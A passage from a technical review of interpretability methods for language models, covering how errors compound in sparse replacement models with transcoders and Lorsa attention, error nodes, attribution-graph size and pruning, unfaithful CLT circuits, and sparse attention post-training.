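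The evidence on SWD is very limited. Yan and colleagues highlight six units from the circuit for ranges of years. A language model labelled each unit using the 20 passages on which that unit was most active. Four labels involve numbers or measurements, which suits the task, and the other two are for punctuation and species names. All the passages come from a sample of only 2,048 tokens, and much of the quoted text is about lobsters, so a unit that seems to respond to measurements might respond to something else in other writing.

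SWD also does less to make its units specific. Unlike a transcoder feature, an SWD unit is a plain weighted sum of its inputs, with no activation function and no penalty for being active, so its value is usually nonzero on every token. The top 20 passages show only the extreme end of its range of values. Yan and colleagues do not assume that each unit has one meaning, and they warn that the factorisation is not unique. A different sparsity level, starting point or set of texts could produce other units that approximate GPT-2 equally well, perhaps with no counterpart to unit 266.

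## How errors build up when both kinds of layer are replaced

Each of the 48 factored matrices in Yan and colleagues' replacement of GPT-2 Small was fairly accurate by itself, but the full replacement had a loss of 3.90, which fine-tuning reduced to 3.44. Errors build up in any replacement that runs without error terms, because every layer after the first receives a residual stream that is already slightly wrong.

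### How an error travels

Count each attention layer and each MLP as one step, so that Qwen3-1.7B has 56 steps. At step n, the original model adds the output of a layer $F_n$ to its stream $h$. The replacement adds the output of a sparse layer $R_n$ to its own stream $\hat{h}$:

$$h_n = h_{n-1} + F_n(h_{n-1}), \qquad \hat{h}_n = \hat{h}_{n-1} + R_n(\hat{h}_{n-1})$$

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) writes out a replacement that keeps its original attention in the same way, with each layer reading what the replacement itself has produced so far. If $e_n = \hat{h}_n - h_n$ is the error after step n, subtracting one equation from the other gives

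$$e_n = e_{n-1} + \big[R_n(h_{n-1}+e_{n-1}) - R_n(h_{n-1})\big] + \big[R_n(h_{n-1}) - F_n(h_{n-1})\big]$$

The old error $e_{n-1}$ stays in the stream. The first bracket is the sparse layer's response to that error, and the second is the new error the layer would make even on an error-free input. Ordinary training reduces only the new error, because the training inputs come from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues point out that their CLT receives unfamiliar inputs as soon as the replacement model runs by itself.

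If the original attention stays in place, $R_n$ and $F_n$ are the same at every attention step, so no new error enters there, although the attention layers still respond to errors from the MLPs. Also replacing attention in Qwen3-1.7B therefore raises the number of places where new error enters from 28 to 56.

How much the errors build up depends on their directions. Suppose 28 new errors each have size 1. Their combined size is 28 if they all point the same way, but only about √28, or 5.3, if they are independent, because independent errors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and the squares of their sizes add.

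| Assumption | MLPs replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, no response | 5.3 | 7.5 |
| Aligned errors, no response | 28 | 56 |
| Aligned errors, each step adds 2% of the incoming error | 50 | 102 |

Replacing attention makes the final error about 1.4 times as large in the first row and twice as large in the second. In the third row, a small response to errors at each step nearly doubles both totals. The ratio between them hardly changes, because the original attention layers would respond to errors too. Real layers may also shrink some errors, and attention errors may differ in size from MLP errors. OpenMOSS has not published scores for its CRM that would show which row is closest.

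### Errors in the attention pattern

An MLP error stays at its own token until an attention layer moves it. From there it can reach every later token, and it can also change where the attention layer looks. Take one Lorsa feature, with pattern weights $A_k$ and values $v_k$ at the source positions. If errors change them by $\Delta A_k$ and $\Delta v_k$, its activation before the top-k rule changes by

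$$\Delta z = \sum_k A_k\, \Delta v_k + \sum_k \Delta A_k\, v_k + \sum_k \Delta A_k\, \Delta v_k$$

The first sum is a weighted average of the value errors, since the weights are positive and add up to 1, so it cannot be larger than the largest of those errors. The second sum multiplies the change in the pattern by the full values, so it can be large even when every value error is zero.

The pattern changes because the scores do. A score is the product of a query and a key, and both come from the faulty stream, so leaving out the constant scaling,

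$$\Delta s = \Delta q \cdot k + q \cdot \Delta k + \Delta q \cdot \Delta k$$

If the direction that a feature matches on is 10% too weak at both positions, for example, the score is 19% too low.

Softmax then turns the score error into a pattern error. Suppose a feature attends to two tokens with scores of 2 and 0 and values of 4 and −1. The table shows what happens when only the first score is wrong.

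| Error in first score | Weights | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 and 0.12 | 3.40 |
| −1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 2.66 |
| −3 | 0.27 and 0.73 | 0.34 |

An error of −1 lowers the activation by about a fifth, while an error of −3 lowers it by about four times as much and makes the feature attend mainly to the wrong token. The same error has less effect when the original gap between the scores is larger. With scores of 8 and 0, an error of −1 lowers the first weight only from 0.9997 to 0.9991. Such errors should therefore affect a free-running replacement less on prompts where attention has a clear target than on prompts where two tokens have similar scores.

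Errors in attention patterns already occur when only the MLPs are sparse. Ameisen and colleagues left attention unfrozen when they ran their replacement model, so its 50% agreement with the original includes the effect of these errors. Lorsa adds another source of error because it has its own query and key weights, so its pattern can be wrong even when its input is exact.

There is little published evidence on running several sparse attention layers together. *Attention Output SAEs Improve Circuit Analysis* describes one test on the GPT-2 circuit for "Mary and John" sentences. For each group of important heads, the researchers replaced the attention outputs of the layers containing those heads with SAE reconstructions. They recomputed the reconstructions in sequence, so errors from one could affect the next. Replacing layers 2 and 4 together worked well, as did replacing layers 5 and 6, but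 layer 0 and the later layers had significant errors. Layers 0 and 3 are also a pair, so the choice of layers mattered as well as their number. The researchers did not replace the MLPs, and the original heads still computed the attention patterns.

### Accuracy at one layer and accuracy of the whole

A low reconstruction error at every layer does not guarantee that the whole replacement predicts well. Suppose two sparse layers each make an error of length 1, and a later feature depends only on the first coordinate, with a weight of 3. Both errors have the same reconstruction loss, but an error along the first coordinate changes the feature by 3, while an error along the second doesn't change it.

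*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, published by Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski in October 2026, distinguishes "reconstruction" from "replacement". Reconstruction is how closely a sparse layer matches the MLP's output, measured by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Replacement is how closely the whole model matches the original's predictions, measured by KL divergence and by how often the two models' most likely tokens match.

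The paper's comparison of transcoders with the most active MLP neurons shows that FVU and KL divergence can change separately. On the open model Gemma 3 4B, the neurons alone had an FVU above 1, which is worse than always outputting the average. With the trained linear correction, their KL divergence fell below that of the transcoders, but their FVU stayed substantially higher. Further corrections lowered only the FVU. The same pattern appeared in other models.

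Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour. The comparison favours the neurons in one respect, because the corrections were trained partly on KL divergence, the measure on which the neurons did better. Transcoders with the same extra training might close some of the gap.

A sparse layer's response to a small incoming error e is roughly $J e$, where J is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. In a second test, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobian of a transcoder at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with that of the MLP it replaces and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The most active neurons, with no trained correction, matched or beat the transcoder across the late layers.

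Neither could get a perfect score. The transcoder has about 47 active features per token, so its Jacobian has rank at most about 47, far below the full rank of 2,560. Even so, a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output well but respond quite differently to a disturbance.

Almost all the agreement came from features that closely match a single neuron in both what they read and write. Those features scored about 0.3, and the rest about 0.05. The rest were also less reproducible. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run, and about half of those resembled single neurons. A larger dictionary can thus reduce reconstruction error by adding many features that would not appear in another training run.

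The replacement score of an attribution graph ranked the methods differently than KL divergence did. On 30 prompts, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than sparsified neurons with a similar number of active units, but another set of transcoders did not. Shabalin and Piotrowski class the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction, despite its name. This is consistent with a result from Lindsey and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders and found that the predictions improved while the replacement score fell slightly.

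All these measurements concern MLPs, since circuit tracing still usually keeps the original attention, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). The gap between reconstruction and replacement could be wider for attention. A Lorsa layer with a small average error may have most of that error on the few tokens where two sources compete, and those tokens may determine the answer.

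### What error nodes repair

Error nodes stop errors from building up on one prompt. At each step, the local replacement model adds a recorded constant, $c_n = F_n(h_{n-1}) - R_n(h_{n-1})$, which cancels the new error exactly. The stream starts without error, so no error reaches the sparse layers' inputs, and the error stays at zero through every layer.

*DifFRACT*, which applies circuit tracing to a diffusion model, records such a constant for attention as well as for the MLPs. For attention, it keeps the original weights and the recorded pattern, so the constant absorbs only small rounding differences. In a CRM, the attention constant absorbs all of Lorsa's reconstruction error.

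The constant is exact only at the point where the researcher recorded it. Suppose the original layer doubles its input and the sparse layer copies it unchanged. For an input of 3, the outputs are 6 and 3, and the error node supplies the missing 3. If a researcher then sets the input to 0, the original layer outputs 0, but the local replacement model still outputs 3. More generally, when an intervention shifts the input by d, the two layers' outputs change by

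$$F_n(h+d) - F_n(h) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_n(h+d) - R_n(h)$$

The recorded constant appears in neither expression, so it cannot make the second match the first.

Ameisen and colleagues measured this mismatch with disturbance tests on their 18-layer model. After one layer, the normalised squared error was about 0.4. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size. The researchers suspect that the size errors come from the frozen normalisation denominators, because the original model rescales a disturbed stream and the local replacement model does not. Per-layer transcoders had a lower error than CLTs after one layer, but the errors of the largest per-layer transcoders then grew somewhat faster.

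Those tests held the attention patterns fixed in both models, so they exclude errors that pass through queries, keys and softmax. A CRM that recomputes its attention patterns during an intervention would also have those errors.

Some interventions are weaker evidence than they seem. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another in Ameisen and colleagues' experiments is nearly certain to match the graph, because both come from the same fixed weights. If the graph has A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A will almost automatically weaken B, so the effect on C is the informative result. The researchers also often had to push features to negative multiples of their original activation to change the model's answer. They suspect that their features only partly capture the mechanisms.

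Error nodes also carry influence that the graph cannot explain, and Anthropic abandoned two designs for sparse attention because such nodes came to dominate the attributions. An attention error leaves more unknown than an MLP error does. An MLP takes input only from its own token, so its error node at least shows which position the missing information came from. With an attention error at the last word of a prompt, the missing information could have come from any earlier word.

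### Moving active features to the hardest layers

One way to reduce new error is to give more active features to the layers that need them. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, tested this with CLTs on the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. The usual top-k rule would keep 10 features in each layer. Their method puts the features of all 36 layers into one pool for each token and keeps the 360 with the highest scores:

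$$score_i^{\ell} = \max(z_i^{\ell}, 0)\, \big\lVert [\,w_i^{\ell \to \ell};\; \ldots;\; w_i^{\ell \to L}\,] \big\rVert_2$$

Here $z_i^{\ell}$ is the feature's input to the activation function, and the norm covers all the vectors the feature writes, from its own layer $\ell$ to the last layer $L$.

With 10 active features in every layer, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was about 5% to 12% in the first few layers but above 40% in layers 15 to 19. The pooled method gave layer 16 an average of 14.4 active features and the last layer 0.9. It lowered the FVU of layers 15 to 19 by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. Overall, the FVU fell in 27 layers and rose in the last nine.

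The table compares it with three alternatives. JumpReLU, the activation function in Anthropic's CLTs, gives each feature a learned threshold, and a penalty controls how many features are active. BatchTopK pools features across layers and tokens during training, then switches to fixed thresholds. The graph scores are averages over 100 prompts.

| Method | Active features per token | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
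|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Pooling improves every measure slightly over a fixed number per layer. JumpReLU has the worst FVU but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute that score to its larger number of active features, which gives the graph more paths that avoid error nodes.

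Scaling up would reduce the error slowly. Doubling the number of features per layer lowered the FVU by about 11%, and doubling the number of active features lowered it by about 9%. If those trends continued far beyond the tested range, halving the FVU would take about 76 times as many features per layer, or about 200 times as many active features, which would no longer be sparse.

The method also needs the inputs to all 36 layers before it can choose which features to keep, which is a problem when the replacement runs by itself. The original model supplies those inputs during training and when a researcher builds a graph, but without it, the replacement has to choose layer 1's features before the input to layer 36 exists. Fixed thresholds would avoid this problem, but switching to them raised BatchTopK's FVU from 26.98% to 29.04%.

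Zhuo and colleagues replaced only MLPs. A CRM could also pool its Lorsa and transcoder features instead of keeping 64 in every dictionary, but the hardest attention layers may not be at the same depth as the hardest MLPs. The middle attention layers were the easiest to replace in the GPT-2 test with attention SAEs, but Lorsa explained the least variance in the middle layers of the chess network BT4.

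### Training layers together

A sparse layer can learn from the response term in the error equation only if it trains on a stream that earlier sparse layers have already disturbed. Training all the layers at the same time is not enough to teach them to handle each other's errors. CLT training adds up the reconstruction losses of every layer, but each encoder takes its input from the original model's stream.

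The sparsely-connected transcoders for Pythia-70m were trained partly this way, and their errors still compounded. End-to-end training goes further by optimizing the predictions of the whole replacement. Shabalin and Piotrowski used it alongside reconstruction for their neuron corrections, and Lindsey and colleagues used it to fine-tune GPT-2's transcoders. KL divergence fell considerably in both cases, so existing sparse layers could probably be made to work better together.

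The risk is that a later layer learns to cancel an earlier layer's error. Suppose layer 5 adds an error of 1 in some direction. Under a loss based only on the final prediction, layer 10 can learn to add −1 in that direction. The predictions improve, but layer 10 now reconstructs its own MLP less accurately, and one of its features performs a correction that has no counterpart in the original model. A combined loss limits this because it also penalises the new error at layer 10. It would still be worth checking whether the features keep their meanings after fine-tuning, and whether interventions predict the original model's behaviour better than before.

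For attention, end-to-end training could help with tokens where a small error in the attention scores changes the model's prediction, since a loss on predictions penalises those errors most. A loss on Lorsa's output alone can also let its attention pattern differ from those of the original heads. Adding a loss term for the pattern would be awkward because a Lorsa group may combine the work of several heads, leaving no single original pattern to match.

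### Perfect reconstruction of the wrong circuit

A replacement can have no error at any layer and still compute its answer differently from the original model. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, the conference version of the argument from LessWrong, demonstrates this with a network small enough to build by hand. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. Its first MLP computes the two XORs, and its second combines them with AND.

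A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both MLPs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote the outputs of both MLPs directly. Four of these features each activated on one of the four inputs that make the answer true, and another four activated on cases in which one XOR is false. In the real network, the second MLP uses the results of the first, and the network can't compute the answer without the second MLP's one neuron. Transcoders trained separately on each layer kept the two steps.

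The sparsity penalty helps explain the shortcut. Anthropic's version depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's output vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length √4, or 2. If four separate features each write one such vector, their lengths add up to 4. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to later layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features there.

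The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, a CLT had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. The two methods also produced different graphs for how Gemma 2 2B completes a passage from the MIT software licence with the word "sell". In the per-layer graph, general features for lists of present-tense verbs contributed to the answer, and steering them changed the prediction to "selling". The researchers found no such features in the CLT, whose graph looked like pure memorisation. They acknowledge that the CLT could be right about this passage, because nobody knows the true circuit.

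One of several objections from readers on LessWrong was that the licence example might only show a CLT missing one feature. Georg Lange, one of the researchers, replied that the loss function encourages CLTs to miss features in the middle layers, so such cases should recur. Another reader cared about a wrong circuit only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the small network on values other than true and false. Lange agreed that the test would be interesting but said that two different circuits can give the same output for every input, as two methods of multiplication do.

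A third reader had tried one of the proposed remedies, penalizing each layer's output vector separately, on CLTs for Qwen3 models. It made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. This result is informal, but it suggests that the joint length is not the whole explanation.

Later work gives the argument partial support. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, in two open CLTs, the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any neuron in its own layer, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They call this result preliminary. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT had nearly 14 active features in layer 3 although that layer was easy to reconstruct, which they consider consistent with early features performing computation for later layers. But layer 16 had the most active features, so the computation had not collapsed into the first layers.

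None of these tests included sparse attention. OpenMOSS's CRM has a separate transcoder for each MLP, so its features cannot skip layers in this way. However, its graphs need longer paths, where errors can enter at more points.

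## Whether the graphs stay small enough to read

Replacing attention as well as the MLPs adds nodes to the graph. In the CRM of Qwen3-1.7B, each of the 28 Lorsa layers keeps 64 features per position, so a ten-token prompt activates 64 × 28 × 10 = 17,920 Lorsa features. If the transcoders also keep 64, as the file path on Neuronpedia's page for layer 13 suggests, the graph starts with 35,840 features, almost five times the limit of 7,500 that Hanna and Ameisen set for their MLP-only graphs.

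Doubling the features would normally quadruple the possible edges. In a CRM the increase is smaller, because transcoder features receive edges only from their own position. Ten tokens form 55 pairs of positions in which the second can read from the first (counting each position with itself), so the possible edges between features come to:

| Graph | Edges into transcoder features | Edges into Lorsa features | Total |
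|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoders only | 85 million | – | 85 million |
| Transcoders and Lorsa | 32 million | 170 million | 202 million |

Attention scores are a bigger problem. The input to a Lorsa layer with 20 layers below it includes 20 × 128 = 2,560 feature contributions at each position. Each score combines two positions, so it involves 2,560², or about 6.6 million, feature pairs, not counting the embeddings, biases and errors. The layer computes a separate score for each of the 55 pairs of positions and each group of Lorsa features. Residual-stream SAEs with 100 active features per position would need only 10,000 pairs per score.

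The graphs are this large partly by choice. The CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained for a larger Qwen model has 360 active features per token across all 36 layers, while the CRM's transcoders would have 1,792 across 28. Even with fewer active features, Zhuo and colleagues call 100 prompts a substantial evaluation, because every graph requires attribution over every active feature at every position.

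### Pruning by influence

MLP-only graphs are already hard to read. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, write that the graph for a short factual prompt on the open model Gemma 2 2B usually has 600 to 5,000 features. They cite an estimate that an experienced researcher needs about two hours to read one graph.

The standard pruning algorithm keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence, so it leaves more nodes when paths are longer. Suppose an answer depends on ten equally strong chains of three transcoder features. The algorithm keeps 24 of the 30 nodes. If there is also a Lorsa feature between each pair of neighbours, the chains have 50 nodes in total, and the algorithm keeps 40.

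Pruning also handles negative contributions badly, even though it keeps strong ones. It ranks inputs by absolute size, so if a feature has inputs of +10, −10 and +1, its influence is divided among them as 48%, 48% and 5%. The first two cancel, so the net input equals the third, but pruning is most likely to remove the third. Features that only direct attention are also at risk, since a graph with fixed attention patterns gives them almost no influence.

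Lin and colleagues' feature-removal experiments on the chess network avoid the second problem, because attention can change in response. In their main example, they kept 200 features, about 0.3% of those active. However, they note that features with similar functions can be spread over several layers, so removing any one has only a weak effect. The method could therefore leave out a group of features that matters a great deal, because no single member seems important.

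### Shortening the list of pairs

Neuronpedia displays only the top pairwise and marginal contributors to a Lorsa feature's attention. The marginal list is much shorter because it sums over one side of the pair. If $x_q$ is the full stream at the query position, the total contribution of key feature j is

$$c_j = z_{k,j}\; x_q^\top W_{QK}\, f_j$$

where $z_{k,j}$ is the feature's activation and $f_j$ the vector it writes. This needs 2,560 numbers for each side of the score instead of 6.6 million. The cost is that opposite contributions can cancel, as they did for the "city" feature in the earlier example.

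A list of the largest pairs keeps those opposite effects but leaves out the small ones, which can add up. If the omitted pairs contributed an average of 0.0000003 each, together they would add about 2 to the score. In the earlier example with three positions, a difference of 3 gave one of them 91% of the attention. It would help if the tool showed how much of the score its list accounts for.

Neither list explains why the other positions received less attention, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the inhibitory contributions that matter. Comparing two positions at a time makes the search easier, because the softmax denominator is the same for both and cancels:

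$$\log \frac{A_{qk}}{A_{qk'}} = s_{qk} - s_{qk'}$$

On the World War II question, a researcher could subtract the contributions to option A's attention score from those to option B's. Anything that raises both scores equally would cancel out, and the remaining terms would show exactly why B got more attention than A. Option C would need a second comparison. At the last token of a ten-token prompt, a position can have nine competitors for attention, so the researcher still has to choose which ones to check.

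Many edges can share an explanation. In their graph for the "Aunt Sally" prompt, Kamath and colleagues found many edges from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", most of which seemed to do the same thing, connecting an "Aunt" feature to a feature for "the last token was Aunt". Nearly all the strong edges ran through the same few heads. Pairs of first-name features at the query position and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." at the key position explained most of those heads' scores. Lorsa's groups have this kind of sharing built in.

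### Grouping features

Researchers usually finish a graph by hand, merging features with similar meanings into groups called supernodes. Birardi and Paulo automate this step for MLP-only graphs. A language model writes four or five probe prompts that are similar in structure to the original prompt but different in content. The method records where each feature is active on these prompts, then uses fixed rules to assign the feature a role and a name.

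The probes can correct a misleading first impression of a feature. The method names one feature "Say (capital)" because, on the probes, it is most active on the word just before "capital", which may be "is", "the" or "as". On the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the same feature is most active on "is", so that prompt alone might suggest that it detects that word.

The graph for this prompt had 1,182 features after pruning. The automatic method put 458 of them into eight groups, while a person had put 21 into five. The scores below count only paths and inputs that go through grouped features:

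| Grouping | Features used | Groups | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| By hand | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The hand-made graph is much easier to read, but 70% of the influence from the prompt to the answer involves errors or features outside its groups. Even the automatic version leaves out 724 features.

To test whether the groups match their names, Birardi and Paulo tried to change the model's answer from one state capital to another. They suppressed the groups for the original city, state or capital and strengthened the corresponding groups for the target, while allowing attention to change. This produced the target capital for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. Intervening on random features with the same distribution across layers succeeded for 0.7%, and intervening on features chosen for their high influence in the graph succeeded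 for 4.2%. The success rate was 77.8% for book authors and 18.9% for painters.

These rates count a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, after a search for the right strength. The random features were tried only three times per pair, with a similar search, but at a success rate of 0.7% a few more tries would have made little difference. The gap between the groups and the high-influence features is also large enough to show that influence alone is a poor guide to what features mean. With the Dallas groups as the target, the automatic method worked for 40 of the 49 other states and the hand-made groups for 38. This comparison tests only half of each swap, because the groups for the other states always came from the automatic method.

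Applying the method to a CRM would require rules that use z-patterns as well as where features are active. Two Lorsa features can be active on "is" and promote the same kind of answer while reading from different words, one from "Dallas" and the other from "capital". Rules based only on where features are active could merge them and hide the information that Lorsa was meant to add. Lin and colleagues found many chess features easier to interpret within a pathway than in isolation, so grouping could instead begin with how features are connected.

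### Making the original attention sparse

Another way to reduce the number of attention steps is to keep the original heads and train them to attend to fewer tokens. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the fine-tuning that left GPT-2 with 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo with 0.44%.

They add a gate to every link between two tokens in every head. The gate is either open (1) or closed (0), and the probability that it is open depends on the query and key vectors:

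$$G_{qk} \sim Bernoulli\big(\sigma(q_q^\top k_k)\big), \qquad out_q = \sum_{k} G_{qk}\, A_{qk}\, v_k$$

where σ squashes its input to between 0 and 1, $A_{qk}$ is the ordinary softmax weight and $v_k$ the value vector at the source. A closed gate removes the link completely, whereas softmax alone would leave a small positive weight. Training then minimises the expected number of open gates in all layers, as long as the model's prediction loss L stays below a limit τ:

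$$\min_\theta \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\,\lvert G_\ell \rvert \quad \text{subject to} \quad L \le \tau$$

The loss limits were slightly above the original losses. The pressure to close gates rises when the loss is below the limit and falls when it is above, so the penalty doesn't have to be chosen in advance. An extra loss term keeps the predictions close to the original model's. Training took one or two weeks on a single GPU.

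The GPT-2 experiments used texts of 64 tokens, so each head had 5 to 9 open links per text, depending on whether the 0.22% includes the forbidden links to later tokens. All 144 heads together had about 10 to 20 open links per token. In a preliminary test with longer texts, a version of Llama 3.2 1B with about 0.4% of its links found hidden information as reliably as a fully connected version.

The remaining circuits are smaller. To explain 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on a copying task, Draye and colleagues needed 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. On other tasks, the sparse model's circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

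They also trained CLTs for both versions of GPT-2 and built ten pruned attribution graphs. To measure how much of an edge runs through one head, they calculated the edge with and without that head's paths and took the difference, which avoids listing every sequence of heads. On average, covering 90% of an edge's attribution took 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model and 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions within heads. Because closed links contribute nothing, the time for each graph fell from several hours to several minutes.

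One example is the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which GPT-2 completes with "small". The graph had 459 features before pruning and 82 after, with a replacement score of 0.82. It is small mainly because it starts with only about four features per layer and position, compared with 64 in each of the CRM's Lorsa layers, rather than because attention is sparse. Sparse attention has a clearer benefit for the edges, where five heads carry 80% of the attribution from the "large" features to the answer, compared with more than forty in the original GPT-2. Features for text in quotation marks or brackets mainly drive the queries of those heads, while "opposite" and "large" features drive the keys.

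Kamath and colleagues had studied a French version of this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, without changing the model. They too found a limited set of heads turning "small" into "large". When they suppressed "opposite" features on the query side, Haiku began to suggest synonyms of "small". The two models therefore seem to use similar mechanisms, although the "opposite" features act at the end of the prompt in Haiku and at the source word in the other model.

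The sparse model's graph has far fewer attention scores to explain, but each one still needs QK attribution. The attention a position receives also still depends on the scores at other positions, because the softmax denominator includes tokens whose gates are closed. The graph is less cluttered in one way, because the sparse model's heads almost stop attending to the first token from layer 5 on.

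These graphs explain a modified model. On two tasks, only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same before and after training. The overlap between individual links was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% for random pairs of heads. Draye and colleagues don't see this as a failure, since they want to reorganise the computation into something simpler. Their view makes sense for someone who plans to use the sparse model, but the smaller graph is weak evidence of how the original GPT-2 works.

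### The systems side by side

The table compares the main systems. Their graph sizes are not directly comparable, because the tasks differ and because a Lorsa feature, a neuron and a piece of a weight matrix are different kinds of unit.

| System | Units | What computes the attention pattern | Does the replacement run alone? | Size before and after pruning | Evidence of readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
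| CLT graph of Gemma 2 2B (Birardi and Paulo) | MLP features | Original heads | Yes, with the original attention | 1,182 features after pruning, then 8 groups | Swaps between named groups |
| Attention SAEs and transcoders in GPT-2 (Ge and colleagues) | Attention-output and MLP features | Original heads | Not reported for all layers | About 1,850 features per token; pruned size depends on the threshold | Case studies |
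| Multi-token transcoders (Jermyn and colleagues) | Features moved between tokens | Mixtures of original patterns | Not reported | Not reported | Inspection of features |
| Residual-stream SAEs with QK attribution (Kamath and colleagues) | Stream features | Original heads | No replacement model | Not reported | Interventions in case studies |
| CRM of Qwen3-1.7B (OpenMOSS) | Lorsa and transcoder features | Lorsa | It can, but Neuronpedia gives no score | About 35,800 features on ten tokens; Neuronpedia gives no pruned size | Automated tests of Lorsa on another model |
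| BT4 chess network (Lin and colleagues) | Lorsa and transcoder features | Lorsa; original heads during interventions | Not reported | 57,600 features, then 200 | Blind human ratings and chess rules |
| Sparsely-connected transcoders in Pythia-70m | Attention SAE and CLT features | Original heads | Yes, with borrowed patterns | About 100 connections per feature in one run | One feature examined closely |
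| Weight-sparse transformer (Gao and colleagues) | Neurons and channels | Its own heads | Yes | 12 nodes after pruning for the string task | Three circuits studied by hand |
| VPD (Goodfire) | Pieces of weight matrices | Query and key pieces | Only with every piece switched on | 205 pieces per token; 6 or 150 for one prompt | Automated odd-one-out test |
| SWD of GPT-2 (Yan and colleagues) | Units from sparse factors | Factored query and key weights | Yes | Depends on the task | Labels for six units |
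| Sparse post-training of GPT-2 (Draye and colleagues) | MLP features and original heads | Fine-tuned heads | Yes, as a modified model | 459 features, then 82 | Smaller circuits and one case study |

Most of the evidence in the last column concerns single features or a few chosen circuits. The swaps on Gemma are closer to what a reader needs, because they test whether someone can use a simplified graph to predict what the model will do after a change. However, that graph has no attention units.

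### Whether the extra nodes help

Adding attention units makes a graph longer but can shorten the full explanation, because readers of an MLP-only graph may still have to explain the attention behind an edge. In the original GPT-2, the single connection from "large" to "small" depends on more than forty heads. Anyone who wants to know why the information moved has to find those heads and explain the score of each one.

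How much Lorsa would reduce this work depends on whether it combines heads or copies them. Within a layer, it can combine several heads into one feature, and about half the features in Pythia-160M draw on more than one head. It can't combine heads from different layers, because each Lorsa layer replaces a single attention layer. If the forty heads were spread over all 12 layers of GPT-2, this connection would take 12 Lorsa features at best and more than forty at worst. In the chess network, three Lorsa features in different layers carried nearly the same information about one bishop, which suggests that repetition across layers is a real problem.

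The extra nodes therefore seem most worthwhile when the answer depends on which tokens the model attended to, as with the World War II question. When the model just copies the only plausible name, they mostly confirm what the reader had already guessed. A practical tool could start with the MLP-only edges and expand an edge into its Lorsa features only when the reader asks why information moved. That would keep the first view small, but the tool would also need to search for features that affect the answer only through attention, because the first view would miss them.

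Researchers could use Birardi and Paulo's swaps to test whether this helps. They could group the features of a Qwen graph that includes Lorsa and one that doesn't, allowing the same number of groups in each, and compare how well the two sets of groups predict the effects of changes to the model. Some of those changes should affect only the keys or queries, because an MLP-only graph can't help predict their effects.
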